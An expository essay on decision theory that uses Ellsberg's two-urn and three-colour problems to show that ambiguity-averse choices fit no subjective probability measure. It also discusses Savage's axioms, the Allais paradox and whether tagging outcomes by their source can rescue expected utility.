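# Choices that depend on the source of uncertainty, and the limits of utility models

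## How utility models turn choices into probabilities and utilities

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they do not know what their options will lead to. Much of it uses utility models, which assign a number to every option so that the agent prefers the option with the higher number. Most of the theory concerns where those numbers come from.

The American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg used two bets to test the standard models in his 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. Each bet has its own urn of 100 balls, all of them red or black, and pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is red and nothing if it is black. The first urn, called the known urn here, holds 50 balls of each color. The bettor has no idea of the ratio in the second, the unknown urn.

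To rank the bets, a model must include how much the agent values $100 compared with nothing and how probable red is. The probability is known to be one half for the known urn but isn't given for the unknown urn, so the modeler must find one another way or do without. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 theory applies only to the bet on the known urn. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory applies to both bets because it infers the probabilities from the agent's choices.

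### States, acts and outcome distributions

The vocabulary comes from Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954). A state is a description of everything in the world that is relevant to the decision. An event is a set of states. An outcome (Savage's word is "consequence") is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state.

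In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth, unbroken egg may be good or rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The act "break it into the bowl" yields a six-egg omelet in the state where the egg is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs in the state where it is rotten. Any further doubt is represented by adding states. If the cook is also unsure whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet, there are four states instead of two.

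Outcomes must be defined with the same care. Savage imagines someone who must buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic, and who would change their choice on learning that there will be no water nearby. He counts things like a swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a useless racket, as outcomes, but not owning a bathing suit. If owning the suit were an outcome, its value would seem to depend on the state.

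For the two urns, four states are enough, one for each pair of colours that the two draws might produce:

| | Known red, unknown red | Known red, unknown black | Known black, unknown red | Known black, unknown black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 on red, known urn | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| $100 on red, unknown urn | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

One could split these four states further by the number of red balls in the unknown urn. This would cause no problems, because each state would become a set of finer states.

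So far there are no probabilities. A probability measure P gives every event a number that is never negative, gives 1 to the set of all states, and adds up: if two events share no state, the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities. With P in hand, every act f turns into an outcome distribution, or lottery, which is a list of outcomes with the probability of each. The chance of outcome x is the probability of the states in which f yields x:

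p(x) = P({s : f(s) = x})

Suppose the bettor's P assigns 1/4 to each column of the table. The first bet pays in columns one and two and the second in columns one and three, so both become the same lottery, which pays $100 with probability 1/2 and $0 otherwise. A bettor who suspects that the unknown urn is mostly red might instead assign the columns 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. Red from the unknown urn then has probability 0.6, so the second bet is better. In both cases, the lottery includes only prizes and their probabilities, not which urn the probabilities came from. An agent who ranks acts only by their lotteries therefore cannot take the urn into account.

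### Von Neumann and Morgenstern: the probabilities are given

Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from lotteries. Probabilities are part of the description of each option, as they are with dice or with the known urn. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, trace the basic formula back to Bernoulli in 1738. The value of a lottery is its expected utility,

V = Σ p(x)u(x),

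the utility u(x) of each outcome multiplied by its probability and summed over all the outcomes. What von Neumann and Morgenstern added was a formal footing, a set of conditions on preference from which the formula follows.

The key condition is the independence axiom, which von Neumann and Morgenstern relied on without stating it explicitly. Take any lotteries p, q and r, and a coin that lands heads with probability strictly between 0 and 1. One option gives p on heads and r on tails. The other gives q on heads and r on tails. An agent who satisfies the axiom ranks these two options the same way she ranks p and q, since both give r on tails.

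The formula can also be used to measure u. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so we can set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. To find u($40), we look for the chance of winning $100 that the agent finds exactly as good as $40 for certain. If that chance is 0.55, then u($40) = 0.55.

On this scale, the bet on the known urn has value 1/2. The formula cannot assign a value to the bet on the unknown urn, because the formula is defined only for lotteries and no lottery is given. This gap is serious if, as Machina and Siniscalchi remark, most uncertainty outside gambling halls is like that of the unknown urn.

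### Savage: only the acts are given

Before Savage, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out a way to infer a person's beliefs from her choices in 1926, which Machina and Siniscalchi reconstruct. Ramsey first looks for a proposition whose truth she does not care about in itself, and on which she is equally happy to bet either way, whatever the prizes. He uses this proposition as a 50–50 coin to measure how much she values various outcomes. Suppose she is then indifferent between an outcome of value a for certain and a gamble that yields value b if another proposition R is true and c if it is false. Her degree of belief in R is (a − c)/(b − c). For example, if she values a sure 0.3 as much as a gamble that yields 1 if R is true and 0 otherwise, she believes R to degree 0.3.

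Ramsey had to assume from the start that people maximise expected utility, and he needed the 50–50 proposition. Savage assumes neither and starts only from a preference ranking over acts.

His test of likelihood uses two more eggs, one brown and one white. An observer offers the person about to open them a dollar for naming one that turns out to be good. The observer will also replace both eggs with guaranteed good ones whatever happens, so the person has only the dollar at stake. If the person names the brown egg, Savage says, that person considers it more likely to be good than the white one. More generally, an agent considers event A more probable than event B if they would rather have a given prize depend on A than on B.

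This definition works only if the agent's choice between bets does not depend on the prize. Savage makes this his postulate P4. He admits that someone might choose carelessly over a penny and differently over a dollar, and he handles this by pretending that thinking takes no effort. Under P1, the agent either prefers one of any two acts or is indifferent between them, and her ranking never runs in a circle. P2 is the sure-thing principle. P3 is that her ranking of outcomes stays the same whichever event occurs, and P5 is that she prefers at least one outcome to another.

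These five postulates order events from less to more probable but don't assign them numbers. One way to do that is with a coin the agent considers fair. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 equally probable sequences. If she would rather bet on rain tomorrow than on any 307 of those sequences, but would rather bet on 308 of them than on rain, her probability of rain is between 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.30. More tosses narrow this range. Savage thought a perfectly fair coin "a considerable idealization" and adopted a different postulate, P6. Under P6, an agent who prefers betting on C to betting on B can divide the world into pieces so small that adding any one of them to B would not change her preference. A long enough run of tosses with almost any coin provides such pieces. Savage acknowledged that P6 is logically stronger than the assumption it replaces, but he found it easier to believe.

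From these postulates he derives a unique probability measure P. Every act now has a lottery, and utilities follow much as they do for von Neumann and Morgenstern. The value of an act is

V(f) = Σ P(s)u(f(s)),

summed over the states s when there are finitely many of them. Both P and u belong to the agent. Two people with the same information may have different P's, which is why there are horse races.

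### The sure-thing principle

Savage introduces P2 with the example of a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without waiting to find out. Savage calls this reasoning the sure-thing principle, and he knew of no other principle beyond logic "that finds such ready acceptance", except perhaps the consistent ranking in P1. But he would not use it as an axiom in that form, because it refers to what the agent would do if she knew something, and his theory has no term for knowledge. He replaced it with P2, which refers only to preferences between acts. Under P2, a choice between two acts must not depend on the states in which both give the same outcome. Later writers mostly use the name "sure-thing principle" for P2 itself.

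The table shows four bets on tomorrow's weather, where exactly one of the three columns will come true.

| | Rain | Snow | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| g | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| f′ | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| g′ | $0 | $100 | $100 |

If the day is dry, acts f and g both pay nothing, while f′ and g′ both pay $100. Otherwise, f′ gives the same outcome as f, and g′ gives the same outcome as g. An agent who prefers f to g must therefore prefer f′ to g′.

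An agent who prefers f to g treats rain as more probable than snow, and one who prefers f′ to g′ treats "rain or dry" as more probable than "snow or dry". P2 requires her to make both judgments or neither. An additive measure has the same property, because adding the same separate event to both sides of a comparison never reverses it. If an agent violates P2 in a table like this one, no additive measure can represent her bets. Whether that makes her irrational is disputed.

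Machina and Siniscalchi point out that an agent whose utility for money varies with the state can satisfy P2 without revealing a clear ranking of likelihoods. A homeowner might stake a prize on her house burning down because $100 would matter more to her then, not because she expects a fire. Her bets can be read as beliefs only if P4 also holds.

### What a representation theorem claims

Savage's result is a representation theorem. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, then there exist a probability measure P and a utility function u such that she prefers act f to act g exactly when f has the higher expected utility under P and u. She chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, whether or not she calculates it or has even heard of probability.

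Savage deliberately wanted decisions, at least in principle, to settle what a person prefers, and he distrusted introspective reports. He distinguished two uses of the axioms. They can be used to predict behaviour, though he called such predictions crude and often wrong, or a person can use them to check her own decisions for consistency, much as she might check her beliefs for contradictions. The second use was the one he cared about. Ramsey had moved the same way. His 1926 essay gave subjective probability a psychological reading, which he replaced with a consistency condition in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, claims less for the theory than Savage did. He sees an expected-utility analysis as only an argument that compares the problem at hand to a gambler's problem in a pure game of chance, and he thinks the comparison is sometimes poor.

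A single choice proves very little about a person's probabilities. Ellsberg gives the example of someone who is indifferent between betting on heads and betting on tails. She might give each a probability of one half, or she might look only at the worst outcome of each bet, which is the same for both. Her indifference shows equal probabilities only if she has probabilities at all, and it takes a whole pattern of choices to establish that she does.

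### Knight's distinction and the reply to it

The unknown urn seems to fit an older distinction, which the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) to explain profit. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure because they know, from calculation or past statistics, how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases. He kept "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot measure, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. A firm that knows the probabilities can spread its losses over many ventures and, as Knight puts it, convert them into fixed costs, but it cannot do this with a one-off judgment about the future.

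Decision theorists now mostly use "uncertainty" for both kinds and call the kind without known probabilities "ambiguity", which was Ellsberg's word.

Ellsberg sets out a reply to Knight based on the work of Ramsey and Savage. People will bet on events for which there are no statistics. If their bets satisfy the axioms, an observer can infer a probability for each of those events, wherever the probabilities come from, so the uncertainties Knight called unmeasurable can be measured.

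It is unclear how far Knight would have objected. Ellsberg reads him as holding that numerical probabilities do not apply under uncertainty. Machina and Siniscalchi, following LeRoy and Singell, argue that Knight denied only that objective probabilities exist in such cases, and that he expected people to form subjective ones anyway. Knight's text seems to support them. He writes that when only a single case is involved, "there is no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty", because the individual turns his opinion into a ratio of successes to trials and feels towards it as he would towards any other probability. Knight qualifies this claim, but it is close to what Savage's axioms imply.

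Suppose a bettor does not mind whether she stakes her $100 on red or on black from the unknown urn. If she satisfies Savage's axioms, her probability for each colour is 1/2, so a bet on red is the same lottery with either urn, and she must be indifferent between the urns. Many people would rather draw from the known one. Ellsberg saw that the axioms made it possible to test Knight's vague claim that people do not act on probabilities for certain events. The claim now means that someone's choices over those events violate the axioms, and that she stands by those choices after thinking them over.

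## Why no outcome distribution fits Ellsberg's choices

Ellsberg asks his reader four questions about bets on the two urns. Every bet pays $100 if it wins and nothing if it loses. He first asks whether the reader would rather bet on red or on black with the unknown urn, and then asks the same about the known urn. He then asks which urn the reader would rather draw from if they have to bet on red, and which if they have to bet on black.

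Ellsberg reports that most people don't care which colour they bet on with either urn, but would rather draw from the known urn whether they bet on red or black. A small minority prefer the unknown urn in both cases. Others are indifferent throughout, and only they satisfy Savage's axioms.

Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He put hypothetical questions to people he knew, several of them prominent economists and statisticians, under what he calls "absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and he gives no count of the answers. He cited one real experiment, by the economist John Chipman, which had an almost identical design and similar results. Machina and Siniscalchi list many later experiments, on students, actuaries, managers and trade union leaders, which mostly found the same preference for known odds. The proofs below apply to anyone who gives the typical answers, however common those answers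 are.

Ellsberg had already begun collecting answers when he discovered that Knight had imagined the same comparison. Knight thought that a man who did not know the ratio of the balls "would have to act on the supposition that the chances are equal". The typical answers are inconsistent with that supposition, and they do not depend on total ignorance of the ratio. When Ellsberg let people imagine that they had drawn a small sample from the unknown urn, one red ball and one black, or two of each, they became somewhat less reluctant to bet on that urn but would still pay much less to do so than to bet on the known one.

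### The proof for two urns

Suppose an agent gives the typical answers, and suppose that some probability measure P turns her bets into lotteries and that she ranks the bets by those lotteries alone. Each urn contains only red and black balls, so

P(known red) + P(known black) = 1

P(unknown red) + P(unknown black) = 1.

Assume also that she always prefers a greater chance of $100 to a smaller one. She would rather bet on red from the known urn, so

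P(known red) > P(unknown red).

She would rather bet on black from the known urn as well, so

P(known black) > P(unknown black).

Adding the two inequalities gives 1 > 1, so no such P exists. The same argument with the inequalities reversed rules out a P for the minority who prefer the unknown urn both times.

The proof holds whatever the agent believes about the contents of either urn. It doesn't use the fact that the known urn is half red, or that she has no idea what is in the other. If she suspects that the experimenter put too few red balls in the unknown urn, that explains why she avoids betting on red there, but it should also make her more willing to bet on black there.

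We need monotonicity, the assumption that a higher chance of the prize is better, to turn each preference into an inequality. Without it, a preference for the known urn would show only that the two chances differ. Suppose an agent gives red and black probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in the unknown urn and 0.5 each in the known one, and prefers a chance of 0.5 to either 0.4 or 0.6. She gives the typical answers, and her ranking depends only on lotteries. If she likes 0.4 and 0.6 equally well, she is also indifferent between the colours. But she is turning down a 60% chance of $100 for a 50% chance of the same $100, and nobody has suggested that Ellsberg's respondents were doing this.

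People do sometimes violate monotonicity. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, cites an experiment by Birnbaum and Navarrete in which most subjects chose the second of these lotteries over the first:

- a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96
- a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96

The first lottery is better because its chance of paying at least a given amount is never lower and is sometimes higher. Neth attributes the mistake to quick heuristics. The first lottery's advantage is easy to miss among four different prizes and six percentages. Such an advantage is much harder to miss with a single prize of $100, so monotonicity seems a safe assumption for Ellsberg's bets.

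### Why curved utility does not help

Risk aversion, as expected utility theory models it, cannot explain why an agent avoids the unknown urn. In that theory, an agent who dislikes risk gains less utility from each extra dollar than from the one before, so her utility function is curved. But each bet pays either $0 or $100, so the shape of the curve between those amounts doesn't affect the bet's expected utility. If we set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1, the expected utility of each bet is the probability of winning it.

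The shape of the utility function does matter if we ask what sum of money she would find exactly as good as each bet. Suppose this sum is $45 for a bet on either colour from the known urn and $30 for a bet on either colour from the unknown urn. Expected utility then requires that u($45) equal both P(known red) and P(known black). These probabilities sum to 1, so u($45) = 1/2. By the same reasoning, u($30) = 1/2, which means she values $45 no more than $30. A curved utility function can therefore explain either sum on its own, but not both together.

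The agent's choices would look ordinary to an observer who studied only one of the urns. With the unknown urn, she is indifferent between red and black, which fits a probability of 1/2 for each, and her price of $30 looks like ordinary dislike of risk. With the known urn, she again seems to give each colour a probability of 1/2, and to dislike risk a little less. The inconsistency appears only when she compares bets on different urns, so probabilities may still describe her bets within a single source.

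### The three-colour urn

Ellsberg's other problem uses only one urn. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. Someone draws one ball at random. The table lists four bets on its colour, with the possible chances of winning each bet in the last column.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly 1/3 |
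| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly 2/3 |

Ellsberg asks his reader to choose between the first two bets and then between the last two. He says people very often prefer red to black, but "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Fewer people make the two opposite choices.

Both patterns break the sure-thing principle, which is why Ellsberg calls this problem a direct test of it. The table has the same form as the one with rain, snow and dry weather. The two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on yellow, so under the principle someone who prefers red to black must also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

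No probabilities fit here either. If more chance of $100 is better, the typical choices require

P(red) > P(black)

P(red) + P(yellow) < P(black) + P(yellow).

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the second line gives P(red) < P(black), which contradicts the first line. Ellsberg points out that changing the amounts of money would not remove the contradiction.

The last column of the table suggests why people choose this way. Adding $100 on yellow gives the bet on black, whose chance of winning was unknown, a chance of exactly 2/3. The same addition makes the chance of winning the bet on red unknown. Epstein and Zhang (2000), in *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events*, call black and yellow complementary because the agent knows how likely they are together but not how likely each is alone. She may well give "red" a probability of 1/3 and "black or yellow" a probability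 of 2/3 when she bets. But her bets on black alone, yellow alone, or red combined with either one do not fit any such probabilities.

Some simpler explanations of these choices fail. An agent who looked only at the worst outcome of each bet, only at the best, or at some average of the two would be indifferent in both choices, because every bet's worst outcome is $0 and its best is $100. Ellsberg also considers an agent who minimises her greatest possible regret, meaning the amount by which her bet might fall short of the other. The possible regrets are the same in both pairs, so she would not switch from red to black either.

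Machina and Siniscalchi describe a 1979 experiment in which MacCrimmon and Larsson varied the share of red balls in an urn of 100. With very few red balls, one would expect people to choose black in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. With a great many, one would expect red and "red or yellow". Neither combination violates the sure-thing principle. But if people dislike unknown probabilities, then as the share of red balls rises, they should switch to red in the first pair before they switch to "red or yellow" in the second. Between the two switches, they should make Ellsberg's typical choices, which violate the principle. MacCrimmon and Larsson tested seven shares between 20% and 50%. They found such a range in the middle, and violations were most common at 33%, close to the share in Ellsberg's urn.

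The two-urn choices also conflict with the sure-thing principle, though showing this takes several steps. Ellsberg labels every ball with the urn it came from and pours both urns into one. The combined urn holds 200 balls: 50 known red, 50 known black, and 100 unknown ones that are each red or black. He assumes that the agent is indifferent between a bet that wins on any known ball and a bet that wins on any unknown ball, since each wins on 100 balls. The table gives a slightly shortened version of his argument. Each row lists the balls on which each bet pays $100.

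| Preferred bet wins on | Other bet wins on | Why |
|---|---|---|
| known red | unknown red | typical answer about red |
| known red, known black | unknown red, known black | P2: both bets now also win on known black |
| unknown red, unknown black | unknown red, known black | P1: swap "all known balls" for the equally good "all unknown balls" |
| unknown black | known black | P2: neither bet now wins on unknown red |

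So a preference for the known urn when betting on red implies a preference for the unknown urn when betting on black, but most people say they prefer the known urn for both bets. An agent who gives these answers violates P1 or P2. Most theorists assume that she violates P2, though some read her as having no complete ranking, which violates P1.

### Probabilistic sophistication

Neither proof from probabilities assumed that the agent maximises expected utility. They assumed only that she turns acts into lotteries with some P, ranks the acts by those lotteries, and likes a greater chance of the prize. An agent who does this is called probabilistically sophisticated. In symbols, her ranking has the form

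W(f) = V(p_f).

Here p_f is the outcome distribution that P gives act f, and V assigns a number to every lottery. Epstein and Zhang describe this as a two-stage procedure in which the agent first uses P to translate the act into a lottery and then evaluates the lottery. V may be expected utility, but it can take many other forms.

V must respect stochastic dominance, which is monotonicity for lotteries with any number of prizes. As Sarin and Wakker (2000) state the condition in *Cumulative dominance and probabilistic sophistication*, the agent prefers act f to act g if f gives at least as high a chance of an outcome as good as x or better for every outcome x, and a strictly higher chance for some x.

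Savage's axioms guarantee probabilistic sophistication, but they also force V to be expected utility, which isn't necessary for finding out what someone believes. In *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, Machina and Schmeidler (1992) wanted to separate a person's beliefs about events from her attitude to risk. Earlier derivations of probability from choice had all used some form of the independence axiom or the sure-thing principle, and so had built in expected utility.

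Their theorem drops the sure-thing principle, P2, and replaces Savage's P4 with a stronger axiom called P4*. P4 says that which of two events she would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. P4* adds that it must not depend on what happens elsewhere either. Take two events A and B that cannot both occur, and two acts:

- The first gives a better prize on A and a worse one on B.
- The second gives the worse prize on A and the better one on B.
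- If neither event occurs, the two acts give the same outcomes as each other.

If the agent prefers the first act, P4* requires her to still prefer it when we replace the better and worse prizes with any other such pair, and the shared outcomes with any others. Machina and Schmeidler prove that, given the rest of Savage's axioms, an agent is probabilistically sophisticated if and only if she satisfies P4*.

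P4* keeps a small part of the sure-thing principle, P2. Under P2, changing the outcomes that two acts share can never reverse a choice between them. P4* requires this only when the acts differ solely in which event gets the better prize. A choice between such acts is a comparison of likelihoods, so an agent who has probabilities cannot let the shared outcomes affect it, though she may let them affect other choices.

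Ellsberg's typical choices in the three-colour problem violate P4*. Let A be red and B be black, with prizes of $100 and $0. The shared outcome on yellow is $0 in the first pair of bets and $100 in the second. This change reverses the agent's preference. Machina and Schmeidler's theorem then implies that she cannot be probabilistically sophisticated, as the inequalities already showed.

Sarin and Wakker derive probabilistic sophistication in another way, which shows more clearly how much of the sure-thing principle it requires. They keep P2 only for acts with two possible outcomes and add a condition called cumulative dominance. Under this condition, if the agent considers "x or better" at least as likely under f as under g for every outcome x, she must find f at least as good as g. Her own bets show what she considers more likely. Together with Savage's other axioms except P4, which now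 follows, these two conditions are equivalent to probabilistic sophistication. So any agent who acts on probabilities must obey the sure-thing principle in bets with only two prizes, which include all of Ellsberg's bets.

Sarin and Wakker note that when a problem has only two outcomes, an agent is probabilistically sophisticated if and only if some probability measure gives one event at least as high a probability as another exactly when she finds a bet on the first at least as good as a bet on the second. Testing her with a single prize of $100 is therefore harmless, because if no measure fits these simple bets, adding more prizes cannot produce one.

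### The Allais agent still has probabilities

Eight years before Ellsberg's paper, the French economist Maurice Allais had published a different counterexample to expected utility. All of its probabilities are known. Suppose that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides the prize:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
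| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Some people prefer A to B, since A makes them a millionaire for certain, but prefer D to C, since a 10% chance of winning is hardly worse than an 11% chance and the prize is five times as big. These preferences violate the sure-thing principle, because A and B give the same outcome as each other on tickets 12–100, as do C and D, and on tickets 1–11 C matches A and D matches B.

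Neth shows that it also violates expected utility. If u($0) = 0, u($1 million) = 1 and u($5 million) = v, then preferring D to C requires 0.10v > 0.11, so v must be greater than 1.1. Preferring A to B requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10v, so v must be less than 1.1.

But a function of lotteries can still describe these choices. Let v = 2, and let the agent transform probabilities with the weighting function w(p) = p² before she uses them. She applies w to the chance of winning at least a given prize. Getting $1 million adds 1 to her utility, and getting $5 million instead adds 1 more, so the value of a lottery is

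V = w(chance of at least $1 million) + w(chance of $5 million).

With w(p) = p, this is just expected utility. The table compares the two.

| | Chance of at least $1 million | Chance of $5 million | Expected utility | Value with w(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

The weighted values put A above B and D above C, as Allais's example requires. Squaring barely changes a chance at or near 1, but it reduces the 10% chance of the larger prize to a weight of 0.01. In B, this weight is too small to make up for the 1% risk of getting nothing.

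If this agent faces Ellsberg's urns and gives red a probability of 1/2 in both, each bet on red has a weight of w(1/2) = 0.25, and she is indifferent between them. She values both bets less than an expected-utility maximiser would, but by the same amount. If she thinks the unknown urn is 60% red, a bet on red there has a weight of 0.36 and a bet on black 0.16, so she prefers the unknown urn for red and the known urn for black. She can never prefer the known urn for both colours, because w rises with p. Those preferences would again require both red and black to be less probable in the unknown urn than in the known one, which is impossible because the two probabilities sum to 1 in each urn.

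The Allais agent breaks P2 but not P4*. P4* applies only when two acts differ solely in which event gets the better of two prizes, and A and B differ in more than that. The restricted sure-thing principle that Sarin and Wakker keep does not apply either, because the choice involves three different prizes.

Neth argues that we should not conclude that someone like this has no subjective probabilities, since she presumably relies on them when she decides that A is better than B. In *Bayes Without Bernoulli* (1994), Machina and Schmeidler go further and argue that Bayesian rationality is essentially a matter of assigning, combining and updating probabilities correctly, whatever one's attitude to risk. On this view the Allais agent can be perfectly rational in her use of probabilities, but Ellsberg's typical respondent cannot, at least if we infer her probabilities from her bets. Neth drops expected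 utility and stochastic dominance and allows many options to be incomparable, but he still takes an agent to consider one event more probable than another if she would rather stake the better prize on it. No additive measure fits the comparisons we get by applying this test to the typical respondent.

### Ranking acts without ranking distributions

A utility function can represent Ellsberg's typical choices. The choices do not form a cycle, so an agent who makes them can still have a complete and transitive ranking of acts. With the two urns, for example, she could rank the two bets on the known urn equally and place both above the two bets on the unknown urn, which she also ranks equally.

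A numerical utility can also represent a ranking of this sort. If the list of acts is finite, we can assign 1 to the worst act, 2 to the next one up, and so on, with equal numbers for acts she likes equally. An infinite list also needs a continuity condition, but that condition doesn't involve probability.

The numbers need not be arbitrary. Ellsberg thought that people who make the typical choices follow a simple decision rule, and that they act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, without expecting it to happen. One such rule for the three-colour urn averages the lowest chance of winning that the urn allows and the chance in the middle of the possible range.

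| Bet | Lowest chance | Middle chance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

An agent who follows this rule prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". She assigns a number to every bet and always chooses the bet with the higher number.

She cannot assign every lottery a value V from which the values of her bets follow. If we give each colour a probability of 1/3, the bets on red and on black become the same lottery, a 1/3 chance of $100. But she values one at 1/3 and the other at 1/6, so V would have to give a single lottery two different values. If we instead lower the probability of black to 1/4 and raise that of yellow to 5/12, we can explain why she prefers red to black. But "red or yellow" then has a probability of 3/4 and "black or yellow" only 2/3,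 so V would have to give a smaller chance of $100 a higher value. The proof for the three-colour urn shows that every other choice of P leads to one of these two problems.

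## Writing the source into the outcome

The proofs against outcome distributions assume that $100 is the same prize whichever urn it comes from. One way to keep expected utility is to deny this. Suppose an agent values "$100 won from the known urn" at 1, "$100 won from the unknown urn" at 0.8, and winning nothing at 0. She thinks red and black are equally probable in each urn. A bet on either colour is then worth 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 with the known urn and 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.4 with the unknown one. These values produce the typical answers to Ellsberg's questions. The contradiction disappears because the two bets on red are no longer the same lottery.

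Writing the source into the outcome may be legitimate. Dietrich notes that outcomes in Savage's framework should ideally capture everything that ultimately matters. If the urn matters to the agent, "$100" is an incomplete description of what she wins.

### How much the tags can explain

To see what else these tags can fit, let winning and losing with the known urn have utilities 1 and 0, and let winning and losing with the unknown urn have utilities w and l. If the agent thinks a bet has probability p of winning with either urn, the advantage of the known urn is

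p − [pw + (1 − p)l] = p(1 − w) − (1 − p)l.

This is a straight line in p, from −l when p is 0 to 1 − w when p is 1, so it changes sign at most once. If we tag only the wins, l is 0 and the sign never changes. An agent who prefers the known urn for even bets must then prefer it for long shots too.

Some agents might prefer the unknown urn when the chance of winning, p, is low and the known urn when it is higher. We can represent them if we tag losses as well. With w = 0.8 and l = 0.1, the advantage of the known urn is 0.3p − 0.1, which is negative when p is below 1/3 and positive above it. But this agent also cares which urn she bets on when she is certain to lose. She would rather bet on green from the unknown urn than from the known one, even though neither urn holds a green ball. And no choice of w and l can represent someone who switches urns twice as p rises.

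Oddly, tagging only the wins makes our first agent dislike the unknown urn most when its contents can't affect her chance of winning. A bet on "red or black" is certain to pay $100 with either urn, but she values it at 1 with the known urn and 0.8 with the unknown one. That gap is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for a bet on red alone. Ellsberg's respondents, by contrast, seem to have disliked the unknown urn because its contents did affect their chance of winning.

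Tagging the urn doesn't help with the three-colour problem, because there is only one urn. Tagging the colour of the winning ball doesn't help either. Any utility the agent gives to "$100 won on yellow" adds the same amount to "red or yellow" as to "black or yellow", so it cannot reverse her preference for red over black. The tag has to depend on the whole bet, not just on the ball drawn.

### Prizes that cannot be staked on every event

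Savage's theorem does not establish the tagged utilities, even where they fit the choices. It applies to agents who rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including assignments that nobody could offer.

To compare the likelihood of red in the two urns, Savage's test requires us to stake the same prize on both. If the prize is "$100 won from the known urn", we would have to stake it on the colour of the ball from the unknown urn. But a win that depends on the unknown urn is not a win from the known urn, so no such bet can exist.

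Savage wanted decisions to settle what people prefer, and nobody will ever have to decide between impossible bets. We could only ask the agent to rank them in her imagination. Expected utility may still describe her choices correctly, but we lose the theorem's guarantee that those choices determine her probabilities and utilities.

### Redescription without limits

Tags can also explain too much. If we may tag the colour as well as the urn, the same choices fit quite different beliefs. For example, we can say that the agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to drawing red from the unknown urn and 0.6 to drawing black, and that she values a win at 1 on red and 2/3 on black. Each bet on that urn is still worth 0.4.

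Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote several decision theorists who worried about this. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that "no longer is zero the same as zero", and Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that the theory becomes empty, as both a description of choice and a standard for it, without constraints on how we interpret outcomes.

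The philosopher John Broome took this point further in *Weighing Goods* (1991). As Mamou reconstructs his argument, even transitivity does not limit preferences unless we add another constraint of rationality. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea. If "tea when the alternative is coffee" and "tea when the alternative is water" are different outcomes, and likewise for the other drinks, her preferences no longer form a cycle.

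Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as distinct only when some difference between them would justify preferring one to the other. A difference in fairness might justify such a preference, but the mere fact that coffee was the alternative would not.

For Ellsberg's urns, we would have to ask whether it is rational to prefer $100 from the known urn to $100 from the unknown one. If it is, these are two different outcomes and the typical choices are consistent with the axioms. If it isn't, they are the same outcome and the choices violate the axioms. The test therefore stops us from redescribing outcomes at will, but we have to decide whether caring about the source is rational before we can apply the axioms, so we can't use the axioms to decide it.

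Baccelli and Mongin also find the test ambiguous. "Rational" might mean only that a preference coheres with the agent's other attitudes, in which case many tags would pass, or that it is justified in some deeper sense. They favour an alternative, which they trace to James Dreier, that distinguishes outcomes only if the agent herself prefers one to the other. Dreier objects to Broome that even if a rational person could have an unusual preference that would explain the choices, this agent may not have it and may simply have violated the axioms. Under Dreier's version, it is hard to find out what she actually prefers, since she may not recognise the distinctions a theorist draws on her behalf.

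In *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, Mamou rejects Broome's demand for an extra constraint. He argues that standard decision theory assumes a representation of the problem that captures everything relevant to the agent, and provides no test of whether that representation is legitimate. This answers the charge that the axioms are empty, because they still constrain the agent's choices once we have fixed the outcomes. But it doesn't help us decide whether "from the unknown urn" belongs in the outcome.

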